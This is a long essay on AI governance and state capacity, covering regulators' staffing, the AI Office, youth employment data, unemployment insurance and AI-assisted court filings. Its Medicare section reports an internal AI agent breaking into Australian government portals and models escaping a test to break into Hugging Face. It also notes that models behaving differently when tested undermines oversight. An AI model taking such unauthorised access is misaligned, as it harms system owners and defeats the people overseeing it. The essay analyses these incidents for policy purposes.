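The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the widest powers of any AI regulator outside China. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, require access to a general-purpose model, evaluate it and order changes. It can have a model withdrawn from the market or fine its maker up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests three weeks after these powers began.

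The European Commission's AI Office has few people to enforce the AI Act. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that its evaluation unit has 36 staff. Eight think tanks and dozens of experts have asked the Commission to raise the number to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech news item. Pay is also a problem, because the office recruited many of its technical specialists on the Commission's ordinary contract scales, which start at around €4,000 a month, while leading AI companies pay experienced researchers many times that.

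The Act's strictest duties apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. At most a few dozen companies can build one, far fewer than the 4,000 mills that Britain's four factory inspectors had to cover. Thirty-six skilled people could examine several of these companies closely, given that a small team from METR studied one in 11 weeks, but they could not watch all of them continuously.

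National regulators, who will enforce most of the rules on high-risk uses, are further behind. Member states had until August 2025 to tell the Commission which authority would be their point of contact. By March 2026 only eight of the 27 had done so, according to 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The postponement of the high-risk rules gives the remaining countries more time but also reduces the pressure to appoint an authority.

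Britain's AI Security Institute has technical expertise but little legal power. It was founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in February 2025. By then it had a budget of about £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and salaries of up to £145,000, high for the civil service. In December 2025 its testers reported that they had found ways around the safeguards of every system they examined. Companies give the institute access to their models voluntarily, often before release, and it cannot demand access or block a release. The Labour government said in July 2024 that it would seek to impose legal requirements on the makers of the most powerful models, but it had introduced no bill by the end of 2025.

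The American testing centre also began as an AI Safety Institute, inside the government's standards agency. Congress allowed it up to $10 million in 2024, less than a sixth of the later British budget. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and assigned it to arrange voluntary tests with industry. At the end of 2026, mandatory testing before release was still a proposal in Washington, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart.

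A testing body can shorten recognition delay, but its findings aren't binding unless a regulator has the legal power to enforce them. Britain and the United States have built testing bodies without such a regulator. The EU has a regulator but still doesn't have enough testers.

### Waiting for evidence

Even a well-staffed regulator may lack the evidence to know what to do. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve rapidly, but evidence about their risks is slow to appear and hard to assess. If a government acts too early, it may lock in rules that do not work, but waiting for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm.

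This is close to Collingridge's control dilemma, with two added difficulties. Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and may behave differently after testing, so testers could miss a dangerous ability before release. Researchers also have few incident reports to show how well companies' precautions work. Most of those precautions were voluntary when the report came out in February 2026, although 12 companies had published or updated safety frameworks in the previous year.

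Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, but they describe a partial solution, which is to require evidence about safety. China, the EU and the United States have begun to introduce safety evaluations, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Such rules are less of a burden if the feared danger turns out to be small, and like the American drug law of 1938, they make companies supply the evidence. But they depend on companies noticing what their own systems do and telling officials promptly.

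### The Medicare breach

An incident in Australia tested how well this works without such a rule. In June 2026 OpenAI asked an internal AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public products. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from Australia's health statistics agency. It then broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records or personal information. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that the agent reached four government systems in all.

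Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from nearly 100 pages of emails and messages that the government released to parliament. In Australian time, the break-in happened on 19 June. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and test runs. On 10 September the company emailed an inbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for tips from the public. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security officials and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard nine days after that. The delays were therefore

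before OpenAI recorded the breach: 19 June to 12 August = 54 days

before it told the agency: 12 August to 10 September = 29 days

before senior officials knew: 10 to 19 September = 9 days

or 92 days altogether, of which OpenAI accounted for 83.

Almost 36 hours of the government's own nine days passed before anyone opened the email, because staff checked the inbox once a day. A weekend followed, and Services Australia did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September. Two days later the government announced the breach, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised how OpenAI had handled it (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*).

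OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation before giving the agencies a full account, but accepted that it should have shared its early findings sooner. Australia's acting prime minister, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September, and said Altman did not mention the breach.

Almost all of this delay was recognition delay. More inspectors would have saved at most nine days. A legal duty to report within, say, three days of discovery would have saved 26 of the 29 days that OpenAI waited, but none of the 54 days before it recorded the breach. To shorten those 54 days, the company or the owners of the systems that agents enter would have to monitor the agents more closely while they run. Nothing in the timeline suggests that Services Australia had noticed the intrusion before the email came, although its security centre operates around the clock.

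Existing reporting laws might have missed the incident too. California counts a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and a break-in to read statistical files causes neither. Chinese and European rules apply mainly to products offered to the public, which this agent was not.

Hacking was already a crime in Australia, and the government said it would investigate whether the breach was illegal. The offence requires a person to intend the unauthorised access, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the agent to break in. This is the kind of specific gap in the law that Bennett Moses describes.

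In July, OpenAI had confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. The Hugging Face break-in prompted the review that uncovered the Medicare breach, and without it the 54 days might have been much longer.

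### Consumer law and regulatory debt

American officials have also used laws much older than AI against AI companies. Since 1938 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has had the power to stop unfair or deceptive practices towards consumers. In September 2024 it accused DoNotPay of deceiving customers by advertising its chatbot as a "robot lawyer", and the company agreed to pay $193,000. A year later the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they tested and monitored the effects of their companion chatbots on children. In 2024 the attorney general of Texas used state consumer law to reach a settlement with Pieces Technologies, which sold AI to hospitals, over its claims about the accuracy of its products.

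Private lawsuits also rely on general law. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him, and based their case on negligence, product liability and the state's unfair competition law. OpenAI denied responsibility for his death.

These cases support Dickinson's view that general law covers most new technologies, and they suggest that it covers AI companies too. The Raines could sue without a legislature first passing a law about chatbots. But they sued only after a death, two years and nine months after ChatGPT appeared.

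Consumer law also limits what officials can punish. A deception case depends on what the company told people, so it is harder to bring one against a firm that promises little. Similarly, the FDA could seize the poisonous elixir of 1937 only because its name was misleading. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive or unfair practice, and it has no general power to test a model before release.

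Ramzanali and Lenhart say that relying on such tools creates "regulatory debt". They borrow the idea from software, where shortcuts taken to meet a deadline make later changes harder. Governments run up a similar debt when they apply laws written for other industries instead of passing suitable ones. They argue that the debt in AI is decades old, because Congress never dealt with data collection, market power and secrecy in the search, cloud and social media businesses that AI now depends on. They want a new expert agency to require safety tests and transparency, protect data and promote competition.

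They apply the same reasoning to an idea from Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, for an industry body modelled on FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers. FINRA enforces laws that Congress passed, and a federal agency supervises it. An AI version would have no laws to enforce and no agency to supervise it unless Congress created them.

The debt argument is persuasive about information, because lawsuits can compensate people after an injury but are a poor way to learn what a new model can do before it injures anyone. It is less persuasive as a general case for new statutes, which can also create debt. The EU wrote a law specifically for AI, added a chapter when the technology changed, and had to amend it again before all of it applied. A new American agency would also take years to recruit staff, as the British factory inspectorate did.

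### Where governments chose not to act

The United States offers the clearest evidence that a government can choose not to adopt broader AI rules even when it has the power to control AI companies. In June 2026 the federal government used an existing law, without creating a new agency, to get a leading company to withdraw its newest models. It may still lack the expertise to decide when to use that power, but officials have given reasons for opposing broader rules. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, summarises reports that Washington resists international regulation because it might hold back innovation, and that Trump has called the idea that AI threatens human existence a "hoax".

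Australia also chose to wait. In December 2025 its government dropped earlier plans for mandatory safeguards and decided to rely mainly on existing law. The Medicare breach strengthened the case for a dedicated AI safety law, which the government now plans for 2027. Britain has a well-funded institute without legal powers, which was likewise a decision by ministers and Parliament.

The EU's position is more mixed. It could not enforce standards that nobody had written, and competing with AI companies for specialists is difficult. But the size of the AI Office is also a budget decision. The Commission already had well over 100 people enforcing its law on online platforms when the AI evaluation unit had 36.

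One country's choices can limit what another can do. According to figures cited by Bengio and colleagues, nearly two thirds of the notable AI models of 2024 came from the United States and about a quarter from China. A European regulator can bar a model from its own market, as a sixteenth-century ruler could punish printers in his own territory. But the regulator has much less control over how a company in California trains and tests its agents, even when one of those agents can break into a server on another continent.

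## AI and jobs, 2022 to 2026

A few companies make the largest AI models, but AI's effect on jobs depends on millions of employers, who rarely have to explain why they did not hire someone. Four years after ChatGPT's release, the United States had not seen a general wave of job losses. Most of the evidence of harm concerns young people looking for their first office jobs, and the main relief programmes were not designed to help them.

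### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used its records to follow between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month at a fixed set of firms. They ranked occupations by exposure, meaning how far a language model could speed up the work, and divided them into fifths. Software development and customer service are among the most exposed.

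Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by 10% in the other three. Compared with what it would have been if it had kept pace, employment in the exposed jobs was therefore short by

1 − 0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.19, or 19%.

The shortfall had been 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap. Young workers in exposed jobs were no more likely than others to leave or lose them, so the difference came from employers hiring fewer people. The declines were largest in occupations where people use AI to do tasks outright rather than to help with them.

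Exposure measures what a model could do, not whether employers use one. Denmark has better data on use because its statistical office has asked firms about AI every year since 2022. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) compared firms that first reported using AI in 2023 with firms that did not use it, measuring each against its own earlier growth. Employment at the adopters was 6% further below trend than at the other firms after two years, and 11% further below by late 2025, again because the adopters hired fewer people. The whole gap came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff. However, firms choose whether to adopt AI, and those that already planned to hire less may have been more likely to adopt it.

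### Other explanations

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the decline. Occupations exposed to AI employ more graduates and boomed during the pandemic. The economist David Deming, quoted in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), points out that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT appeared.

The end of the pandemic boom explains the early part of the fall better than the later part. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations, relative to the least exposed, rose 13 percentage points above its 2018–2019 level by mid-2020 and has since fallen by 30. The first 13 points of the decline, complete by November 2022, only reversed the earlier rise, and the other 17 came afterwards.

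Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, studied government records and found that employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% over ten quarters in the industries most exposed to AI. Higher interest rates may account for up to a quarter of the relative decline.

The effect of education is harder to separate from that of AI. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrank from 18 points to 9. If employers had lost interest in graduates for some other reason, such as disrupted schooling, the smaller figure is the better estimate. But AI is especially good at the written knowledge that universities teach, so the adjustment may also remove part of AI's effect.

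Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, raise a more serious doubt by applying the same classification of industries to earlier recessions. They compared the change in young people's employment in exposed industries with the change in other industries, then subtracted the same comparison for older workers. The result was a relative fall of about 16% in the recent period, 15% around the 2001 recession and 18% around the 2008–2009 recession. Language models can't have caused the earlier falls, but those happened around recessions, in which older workers in exposed industries lost jobs too. The United States has not had a recession since ChatGPT appeared, and the recent fall is unusually large for a period without one.

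The choice of data matters as much as the choice of explanation. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in the ADP records but only 2 in a large Census Bureau survey, which is within the margin of error. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial firms, where both show a gap of more than 20 points, and disagree mainly on education, health and government. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no rise in unemployment among that summer's graduates, even after counting people who wanted a job but had stopped looking.

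AI has probably reduced entry-level hiring in some kinds of office work, since the decline has lasted so long and Danish firms that adopted AI cut back more than other firms. It is much less likely that AI explains the full 19%, or that the figure holds for the whole country.

### The wider economy

Even a real shortfall of this size would hardly appear in national figures. People aged 22 to 25 made up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed fifths. A gap of 21 points among those workers amounts to at most

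0.10 × 0.57 × 0.21 ≈ 0.012,

or about 1.2% of all jobs in the sample. Since 2022, according to the Stanford economic policy institute SIEPR, unemployment has risen by 0.77 points among the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.85 points among the least exposed.

Surveys of workers also suggest few have lost jobs to AI. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a poll of 1,250 Americans in which about 3%, or fewer than 40 people, said they had lost a job to AI since 2023. About 9% credited AI with a promotion. A poll like this doesn't count people who applied for jobs that employers decided not to fill.

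*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, a labour research group, found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the trend from 2005 to 2019 would predict. That trend might have slowed even without AI, and the researchers themselves mention interest rates and the unwinding of pandemic hiring.

The unemployment rate has also become a poor guide to the demand for workers. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, although analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. Unemployment fell anyway because 178,000 people left the labour force.

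Productivity figures do not show a sudden transformation either. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour had risen 2.1% in a year, close to the average since 1947. Labour's share of income has fallen further. The International Business Times reported in December 2026 that employees' pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, and that 2026 was on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. AI may have contributed by raising the profits of the companies that sell it, but the share was declining long before 2022, and the cause cannot be identified from the totals alone, as with wages in the Industrial Revolution.

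Programming shows why a powerful tool can have a modest effect on output. In research that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. Faster coding does little to speed up deciding what to build, testing it and persuading others to use it, which people still have to do.

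### How much time slow diffusion gives

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor built a general argument on this kind of bottleneck in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They start from the premise that a better model changes the economy only after companies build products with it and people and organisations then change how they work. The figures on coding support this, as does Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), which reports that people use AI for only a fraction of the tasks it could do.

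Narayanan and Kapoor argue that these later steps are slow. Electric power took nearly 40 years to raise factory productivity substantially, because owners had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, safety testing and regulation add further delay. A better model does not remove these limits, so they expect AI to change the economy over decades.

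Adoption since then has been much faster than electricity's. The share of Danish firms using AI rose from 15% in 2023 to 43% in 2025. *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate from Ramp, a payments company, that adoption by American businesses rose from under 10% in 2022 to over 50% by February 2026. Ramp's customers are probably quicker than most businesses to buy new software. The Census Bureau's broader survey found that fewer than 10% of firms were using AI in mid-2025.

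Narayanan and Kapoor had already warned against counting users. They cited 2024 research which found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. About half of the Danish adopters said AI had not yet been profitable. Adoption figures therefore do not refute the claim that deep changes take a long time. However, AI agents could shorten that time because they can work with a company's existing software.

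The Danish results cast doubt on the conclusion that slow diffusion gives institutions time. Small firms that adopted AI were hiring less within two years, when many firms had made little profit from it. An employer can leave a vacancy unfilled as soon as it expects AI to do the work, long before it reorganises anything. Entry-level jobs may therefore disappear well before productivity rises.

The argument also depends on governments using the time they have. Past governments often did not. Parliament, for example, took three decades to provide inspectors to protect children working in mills.

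### Unemployment insurance and first jobs

American unemployment insurance pays people who lost a job through no fault of their own and had earned enough beforehand. According to Hyman and colleagues, California's program replaces half of a worker's previous weekly pay, up to $450 a week, for up to 26 weeks. The cap applies to anyone who earned more than $900 a week, so a programmer who earned $2,000 would get less than a quarter of that. In recent years, fewer than three in ten unemployed Americans have received regular state benefits at any one time.

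Unemployment insurance is suited to layoffs, and laid-off office workers use it. In California between 2023 and 2025, 30.3% of claims came from people in occupations highly exposed to AI. But a graduate who has never had a steady job usually cannot claim benefits. If AI mainly harms young people by reducing hiring, most of those it harms will be ineligible.

Governments can design unemployment insurance differently. In Denmark, graduates who join an unemployment fund soon after finishing their studies can draw benefits without having worked. In March 2020 the US Congress created a temporary programme for people whom ordinary insurance excluded, including the self-employed and some who had been about to start a job. States were paying many of them within weeks, but the speed meant weak checks, which let in a great deal of fraud. The Government Accountability Office later estimated fraud across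 all the pandemic unemployment programmes at between $100 billion and $135 billion.

### The China shock

The United States had a programme for workers who lost their jobs to economic change, but it covered only losses caused by foreign trade. Under Trade Adjustment Assistance, which Congress created in 1962, a group of workers could petition the Labor Department. If an investigator agreed that trade had caused their job losses, they could receive retraining and longer income support.

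Chinese imports tested Trade Adjustment Assistance after 2000. In research published in 2016, the economist Daron Acemoglu and colleagues estimated that the United States lost between 2 and 2.4 million jobs to competition from China from 1999 to 2011. *The China Syndrome* (2013), by David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson, compared local areas and found that government payments rose by about $58 per resident for every additional $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker. Only about 23 cents of that came from Trade Adjustment Assistance, the programme meant for these places. More than $8 came from disability insurance, and public health insurance also contributed far more than the programme did.

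Part of the reason was that workers had to know about the programme, file a petition and prove the cause. It was also slow. The Labor Department had 40 days to decide on a petition, and under the later rules workers then had up to 26 weeks to enrol in training. Without anyone missing a deadline, training could begin

40 + (26 × 7) = 222 days

after the petition, or more than seven months, and courses often lasted over a year.

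The workers the programme did reach seem to have benefited. Benjamin Hyman, who later helped build California's tracker of AI-related job losses, evaluated the programme in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018), using records of more than 300,000 workers. Approved workers might have differed from rejected ones in many ways, so Hyman used the investigators' leniency as an instrumental variable. Some investigators approved petitions more readily than others, and each group got its investigator almost at random. Approval raised a worker's total earnings over the next ten years by about $50,000, though the yearly gain had disappeared by the end of that period.

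This is strong evidence because an investigator's leniency is unlikely to affect a worker's pay except through the decision. It applies to borderline petitions, which a stricter investigator would have rejected, and to people who had already held a job. It is less informative about training for people who have never been hired, or about which skills to teach when AI keeps learning new ones.

Congress let the programme close to new applicants in July 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release. The government had run it for decades, so its absence since then is due to a lack of political support rather than capacity.

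### Earlier warning

California began the most practical attempt at earlier warning in June 2026. People who claim unemployment insurance there already choose their last occupation from a list, and Hyman and colleagues matched those answers to measures of AI exposure to create a tracker that is updated monthly. It showed no statewide rise in claims from exposed occupations up to May 2026, but claims had risen among exposed workers with degrees and in the San Francisco Bay Area. It also showed clear jumps in claims after layoffs that companies had linked to AI.

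Other states could copy the tracker cheaply, since it needs only an existing form and a small team of analysts. But it measures layoffs, and most of the evidence so far concerns hiring. Employers already send states quarterly wage records, which would show new hires, but in most states these records leave out the worker's occupation. Adding it would require a change in reporting rules, new payroll software and staff to check the job titles.

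In November 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner proposed a bill that would require large companies to tell the Labor Department how many people they had laid off because of AI and how many vacancies they had left unfilled for the same reason. The bill would provide the missing information if companies answered honestly. New York added a similar question to its layoff notices in March 2025, and for months no employer ticked the box. To check the answers, the Labor Department would need auditors who could examine a company's hiring plans, and even they would struggle to establish why a manager had not filled a post.

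### Automatic relief

*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) proposes relief that starts without a new law. Companies would report where they had installed autonomous systems and which tasks those systems had taken over. Once the effects passed a set threshold, the government would have to review the rules or start retraining, and a fund would automatically pay affected workers and regions. Liu writes about robots, but the reasoning applies equally to office software.

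Such a system would need regular reports from employers, inspectors to verify them and a fund with money already in it. It would also need a reliable threshold. Suppose Congress had promised help once young workers in exposed jobs fell ten points behind their peers. Payments would have started based on the ADP figures for 2022 to 2024, but not based on the Census survey for the same years. American law already extends unemployment benefits automatically when a state's unemployment is high and rising, but that trigger would not take effect in a month like November 2026, when unemployment fell because people gave up looking for work.

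Anthropic's list of policy options from October 2025 included a version of Trade Adjustment Assistance for workers displaced by AI. The old programme's main difficulty was establishing why workers had lost their jobs, and this would be harder with AI. Investigators of trade cases could consult import statistics and ask a factory's customers whether they had switched to foreign suppliers, but nobody keeps comparable records of the work AI has taken over inside a company.

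If relief is open to anyone without work, the government does not have to establish why each person is unemployed. Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, who advised three presidents on economic policy, wants the government to use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. A graduate with no work history could take one of these jobs without proving that AI caused their unemployment. The program would need little data beyond local figures on joblessness and unmet needs, but public agencies would need considerable staff to recruit, train and supervise the new workers. Someone would also have to decide what to do with those workers when private hiring recovered.

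## What AI does to the state's own capacity

AI models can do much of a government's daily work, whereas a spinning frame was of no use to a factory inspector. The models can read documents, draft replies, sort records and look for fraud. They also help people outside government produce documents that officials then have to read. AI can therefore raise or lower a state's capacity while the state is still deciding how to regulate it.

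Some earlier technologies strengthened governments too. The economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso studied the American federal government between 1817 and 1905, when railways and telegraph lines reached different places at different times. They found that the bureaucracy grew as politicians became able to check on distant officials. Samuel Hammond cites their work in *AI and Leviathan*, his 2023 essay series for the Foundation for American Innovation, but he expects AI to weaken liberal governments overall.

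### Hammond's argument

The philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought that people would be in constant conflict without a ruler strong enough to keep the peace, whom he called Leviathan. Hammond applies this idea to technologies that let people harm or spy on one another, such as his imaginary X-ray glasses. Changed norms, self-protection and state enforcement can also happen together, as they did in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Airports tightened security, Congress gave the police and intelligence agencies new powers, and travellers got used to being searched.

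Hammond wants to speed up defensive tools rather than halt AI, so that people can protect themselves and have less need of state inspection. He worries about what happens if dangerous tools spread faster than defences.

He expects liberal governments to fall behind because private firms adopt AI faster and because constitutional rights limit what the state may do with it. If AI could reliably detect lies, for example, a defendant could still refuse the test under the Fifth Amendment, but an employer could secretly run it on a recording of a job interview. People might then turn to gated communities and private platforms for protection that the state no longer provided. A government that saw its authority slipping would be tempted to respond with mass surveillance.

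In a small-scale example from the Foundation for American Innovation series, taxis' share of trips in New York City fell from about 90% to about 10% in five years. Hammond regards this as a shift in control from a public commission to private companies such as Uber, but that overstates what the city lost. The same commission licenses Uber's drivers, and in 2018 the city capped the number of ride-hailing cars and set a minimum pay rate for drivers.

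Hammond also compares AI with printing, but the evidence that print caused the English Civil War is weak, and Parliament was already restoring press controls by 1643. His fear of overreaction is better supported. The Foundation for American Innovation essay that opens the series notes that the airport security measures of 2001 outlasted the fear of terrorism, and that officials have since used some of the new security powers against domestic threats.

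### The narrow corridor

Hammond's idea that a state can become either too weak or too strong comes from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), they argue that liberty needs both a state that can keep order and a society that can hold the state to account. On a chart of the state's power against society's power, liberty survives only in a narrow band near the diagonal. On either side of the band are the "despotic Leviathan", which suppresses its people, and the "absent Leviathan", which cannot protect them.

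Countries stay in the corridor when state and society grow stronger together. Voters who pay more tax demand more say over how the government spends it, and a government they trust can build a larger administration. Hammond contrasts Switzerland, where a decentralised government works well, with Afghanistan, where a weak state left room for the Taliban to impose order by force.

*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) applies the framework to artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that performs as well as the top tenth of skilled adults on a wide range of mental tasks. AGI could push a country out of the corridor in either direction, depending on who adopts it first and how they use it.

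One danger is "perfect enforcement". A law that people tolerate because the police overlook most offences could become oppressive if cameras and AI caught every one. In 2022 the American road-safety regulator had Tesla recall driving software that rolled slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. Human drivers often do this, and the police usually ignore it. But software leaves a record of every breach, so officials can enforce a rule they once applied at their discretion.

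AI also helps people hide from the state. It can invent convincing false identities or design company structures that auditors struggle to follow. Billions of AI agents acting for their users could also produce more activity than officials can track. Bullock and colleagues suggest privacy technologies that let an agency check one fact without seeing a person's whole record. They also want humans to keep control of agencies' AI systems, and governments to try out new institutions before they need them.

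The corridor is a helpful picture but hard to test, because there is no agreed unit for the power of a society. Without one, researchers cannot say how close a country is to either edge, or how far a particular AI system would move it. The claims about overloaded offices and faster officials are easier to check.

### Cheap filings in the courts

Writing to a court or an agency used to take effort, which limited how many people did it. Hammond forecast that by 2032 to 2035 AI-assisted lawsuits would overwhelm American courts and some agencies would receive more material than they could process. Federal court records already allow a partial check of this forecast.

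Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, model the choice facing a person with a legal claim worth v. A lawyer costs p and wins with probability πL. People who represent themselves win with a lower probability, πS, and spend effort worth d on drafting, which AI reduces by a fraction a. Representing yourself is the best choice when

(1 − a)d / πS ≤ v ≤ (p − (1 − a)d) / (πL − πS).

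People represent themselves when a claim is worth pursuing but too small to justify hiring a lawyer. As an invented example, suppose a lawyer costs $10,000 and wins 40% of the time, while people on their own win 10% of the time and put $2,000 worth of effort into drafting. They will then represent themselves for claims between $20,000 and about $26,700. If AI halves the drafting effort, the range widens to between $10,000 and $30,000. The added claims below $20,000 are new work for the court, while those above $26,700 would have been filed anyway, but with a lawyer to prepare them.

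Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, studied about 2.8 million federal civil filings from 2008 to 2025, excluding prisoners' petitions. Before ChatGPT's release, plaintiffs without a lawyer filed 11.3% of the cases. Afterwards they filed 16.9%, and by the last quarter of fiscal 2025 they were filing 22.3%.

| Average filings per quarter | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
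| Plaintiff without a lawyer | 4,152 | 6,423 | +54.7% |
| Plaintiff with a lawyer | 31,654 | 30,637 | −3.2% |
| All civil filings | 36,697 | 37,765 | +2.9% |

Filings by plaintiffs without a lawyer rose by 2,271 a quarter, while filings by those with a lawyer fell by 1,017. Even if all of that decline came from plaintiffs switching to representing themselves, more than half of the increase would be new cases. Total filings grew by only 2.9%, so the kind of case the federal courts receive has changed more than the number.

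AI is probably contributing to the rise in self-representation, but this has not been proven. Zhang and colleagues compared prisoners' petitions with other civil cases in 89 court districts and found that self-representation rose 6.6 percentage points more in the other cases, or 5.7 after allowing for earlier trends. Prisoners are a sensible comparison group because few of them can use a chatbot. However, about nine in ten already filed without a lawyer, so their share had little room to rise whatever the cause. Shah and Levy (2026) report in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* that the increase is concentrated in types of case that need formulaic documents and absent from more complex cases, as one would expect if AI were doing the drafting.

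Cohen-Sasson also looked for signs of AI in the text of complaints, such as unusually even sentence lengths and words that AI models use often. In the two categories of case he examined, the share of complaints with strong signs of AI rose by 9.8 percentage points. By comparison, the additional filings in the table make up 35% of all filings without a lawyer since ChatGPT's release. The samples differ, but the gap between the two figures suggests either that much AI use goes undetected or that something else also encouraged people to sue.

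The complaints that looked AI-written were harder to check and did worse. Excluding complaints on a standard court form, they contained about 6.0 legal citations per thousand words, compared with 4.4 in the others. Judges dismissed 61.1% of the AI-flagged cases that had ended, compared with 53.6% of the rest. The flagged cases were also more likely to end before the defendant had answered, but someone at the court still had to read each complaint before a judge could dismiss it.

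The increase in filings has benefits too. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* suggests that Shah and Levy's results may be a sign that AI is helping people reach court. Cohen-Sasson found no clear difference in how often plaintiffs won, and if the win rate holds, more filings mean more winners. But the new plaintiffs do not seem to be mainly the poorest, since the share of self-represented plaintiffs with fee waivers fell from 42.3% to 35.9%.

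### Limits and lost signals

An overloaded institution can limit how many documents each person submits, but this does little if the growth comes from more people submitting one or two each. The federal courts may have this problem. Among complaints not written on a standard form, Cohen-Sasson found that 79.4% of the AI-flagged ones came from plaintiffs who had not appeared in the sample before, compared with 70.2% of the others. Courts also have little freedom to turn people away, because people have a right to sue.

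American agencies cannot stop reading public comments on their proposed rules, because a court may strike down a rule if the agency ignored a significant comment. Broughel (2026) argues in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* that detailed comments used to be informative partly because they were expensive to write. A company that paid experts to write one probably had something at stake and knew the subject. Now anyone can produce an expert-sounding comment for almost nothing.

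Broughel compares this to the economist George Akerlof's account of the used-car market. Buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad ones offer only an average price, so the owners of good cars stop selling. Similarly, officials who cannot tell which comments are informed may discount all of them, and informed people may stop writing. Fake comments were a problem even before generative AI. New York's attorney general concluded that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 proposal about internet regulation were fabricated.

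How much the public loses depends on how much influence comments had. The Government Accountability Office surveyed 52 federal offices, and almost all said comments had led to some substantive change in their rules. But Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, argues that agencies largely finish their rules before taking comments, and that companies comment mainly to preserve arguments for later lawsuits. If that is right, AI-written comments will do more to delay rules than to worsen their content. The process is already slow. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) describes a revision of one air-pollution limit that took three years, drew 700,000 comments and needed a 200-page explanation to change a single number.

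### Faster officials

Governments are adopting AI quickly. Caputo reports that American federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory. Bullock and colleagues found more than 1,000 in an earlier version. The agencies classed 445 of the 2025 uses, about one in eight, as high-impact. These figures count projects and don't measure results. Most of the uses in the earlier inventory processed data or supported a human decision, and none involved an AI agent carrying out varied and complex tasks alone.

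There is less evidence on whether AI speeds up work. In late 2024 about 20,000 British civil servants tried Microsoft's AI assistant and reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 6% of their working time. A separate evaluation at the Department for Business and Trade did not find that such savings had made staff more productive. Both studies tested models that are now two years old, so they may understate what current models can do.

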